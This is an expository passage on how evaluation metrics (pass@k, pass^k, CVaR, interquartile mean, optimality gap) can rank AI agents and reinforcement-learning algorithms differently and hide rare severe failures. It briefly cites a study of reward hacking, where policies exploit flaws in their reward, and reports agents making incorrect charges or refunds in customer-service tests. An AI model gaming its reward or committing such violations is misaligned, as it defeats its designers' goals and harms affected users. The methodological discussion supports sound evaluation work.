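Benchmarks that record only success or failure can also rank agents differently depending on how they combine repeated attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) analyses three common measures: the average success rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k), and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k).

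Suppose agent A always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has an 85% chance of solving any task on each attempt. B has the higher average. With five attempts per task, B also solves nearly every task at least once, compared with 80% for A. But A succeeds on all five attempts for 80% of tasks, compared with 44% for B. B is therefore better for a user who can check the results and try again, while A is better for one who needs the same task to work every day.

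Milletarì and Kundu say that their analysis doesn't replace an evaluation of how severe failures are. They also show that repeating the same tasks reduces only part of the uncertainty. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding more tasks can reduce it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure severity in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service, using 12 measures of reliability. Their overall score averages consistency between repeated attempts, robustness to changes such as rephrased instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. This score rose only slightly while accuracy improved much more.

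Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall score because they consider such violations a "tail phenomenon" that an average would obscure. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. On their scale, this agent has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower that score by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

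The separate safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it is 1 minus the average severity over all tasks. A severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25, so severe violations on 1% of tasks give the same score as minor violations on 4%. Rabanser and colleagues also break down violations by severity for the customer service tasks, which avoids this problem. The newest models had far fewer violations on these tasks, mostly incorrect charges or refunds. But with 26 tasks and five attempts at each, a violation that happens once in 1,000 attempts would have only about a 12% chance of appearing.

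*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst case and CVaR alongside the average. The agents had to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Eight models each did five tasks ten times. Scores ran from 0 to 1, so the table gives losses as 1 minus the score.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
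|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| 80% CVaR | 0.280 | 0.201 |
| Largest loss | 1.000 | 0.213 |
| Runs with a loss above 0.1 | 28% | 40% |

GPT-5 is slightly better on average and has fewer runs with a loss above 0.1. Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, has the better CVaR and never fails badly. An evaluator could therefore justify choosing either model by picking the measure that favors it.

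The difference in CVaR may come from a single run. GPT-5's ten worst losses (the worst 20% of its 50 runs) add up to 2.8. If only one of them was a complete failure, the other nine averaged 0.20, the same as Haiku's. If such a failure happens once in 50 runs on average, 36% of repeat tests would not include one, and in those tests the two CVaRs would be about equal.

Finding the cause of a failure can be more useful than ranking the models, because a developer can fix the fault without knowing the model's CVaR. GPT-4o ranked fifth by average, but it sometimes scored zero on the duplicate-removal task. Zhang and colleagues repeated that task 30 times and found that the model often began by requesting page 0, an off-by-one error. It succeeded in all 14 runs in which it tried a different page number and failed in the other 16.

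### The interquartile mean

Research on reinforcement learning usually compares learning algorithms rather than individual policies. An algorithm produces a different policy each time it trains with a new random seed, so researchers train several policies on each of several tasks and combine their scores. They seldom train enough policies for a reliable comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when researchers compare raw scores from five training runs per game on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games, a worthless change to an algorithm looks beneficial more than half the time.

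Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed combining the scores with the interquartile mean, which is calculated by pooling the scores from all tasks and training runs, discarding the best and worst quarters, and averaging the rest. The result depends much less on a few unusual scores, and *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) cites it as suitable for as few as three to ten training runs per task.

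*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains that Atari results are often heavy-tailed because a small number of runs achieve exceptionally high scores. That is a reason to discard the best quarter of scores, but the interquartile mean also discards the worst quarter. On a benchmark of 26 games, an algorithm could score close to zero on six games and have the same interquartile mean as if it had been merely poor at them.

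The interquartile mean of one policy's runs would leave out any disaster that happens in less than a quarter of them. For the Pareto loss with α = 1.5, the interquartile mean is 1.67, close to the median of 1.59. If α falls to 1.1, the true mean rises from 3 to 11, but the interquartile mean rises only to 2.04.

Agarwal and colleagues were comparing algorithms, and there is a good argument for ignoring failed training runs in such comparisons. A developer can train ten policies, test them and deploy the best, so a failed run wastes computing time but need not hurt anyone. The argument is weaker if each run is very expensive or if the policy keeps learning after deployment. It doesn't apply to a policy that trains well and then fails on rare occasions.

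The choice of measure can change published rankings. *SUN* (2026) compares methods that train simulated robots to reach new places. Its main method ranks first by every overall measure, but a variant ranks second by the interquartile mean and fifth by the median, because it collapses in some training runs on the two hardest mazes. The median in such comparisons is usually taken over the average score on each task, so collapsed runs still lower it. A weaker but steadier method ranks higher by the median than by the interquartile mean. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) also finds that which algorithm looks best depends on the measure, the data and the amount of tuning effort.

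The JumpStart study reports the optimality gap as well as the interquartile mean. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, with scores above the target counted as zero shortfall. Like the interquartile mean, it limits the influence of exceptional successes, but it counts every failure. Suppose the target is 1 and three policies score 0.2, 1 and 5. Their mean score is 2.07, more than twice the target, but their optimality gap is 0.27, all of it from the policy that scored 0.2.

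In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Chan and colleagues measure the spread of results by the distance between the quartiles, and risk by CVaR, which averages the bad results that the interquartile mean leaves out. During training, they apply CVaR to sudden drops in performance and to drawdown, the distance below the best level so far. They also apply it across training runs and across repeated runs of a finished policy. In their examples, these measures revealed weaknesses that the mean and median had hidden. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several of them to rank algorithms for controlling a simulated epidemic.

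The interquartile mean is now common, including in safety research. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies policies that exploit flaws in their reward instead of doing what their designers want. It uses nine training runs per method, discards the two best and the two worst, and averages the middle five. A method could therefore fail completely in two of the nine runs without affecting that average. Bista recommends robust averages for general use but adds that tests of safety-critical tasks should also report the worst case and CVaR.

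That advice is hard to follow across training runs mainly because the runs are expensive. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the 95% confidence interval for the average score is about ±40% with three training runs and ±22% with five. For language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that confirming an improvement of two percentage points takes about 99 training runs of each version, given the variation it measured. Those figures are for averages. With five training runs, the worst 20% is a single policy, and the 95% CVaR across runs is just that policy's score.

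Running a finished policy many times usually takes much less computation than training another. A researcher who has enough computing time for only five training runs can still test each of the five policies thousands of times and report a separate CVaR for each.
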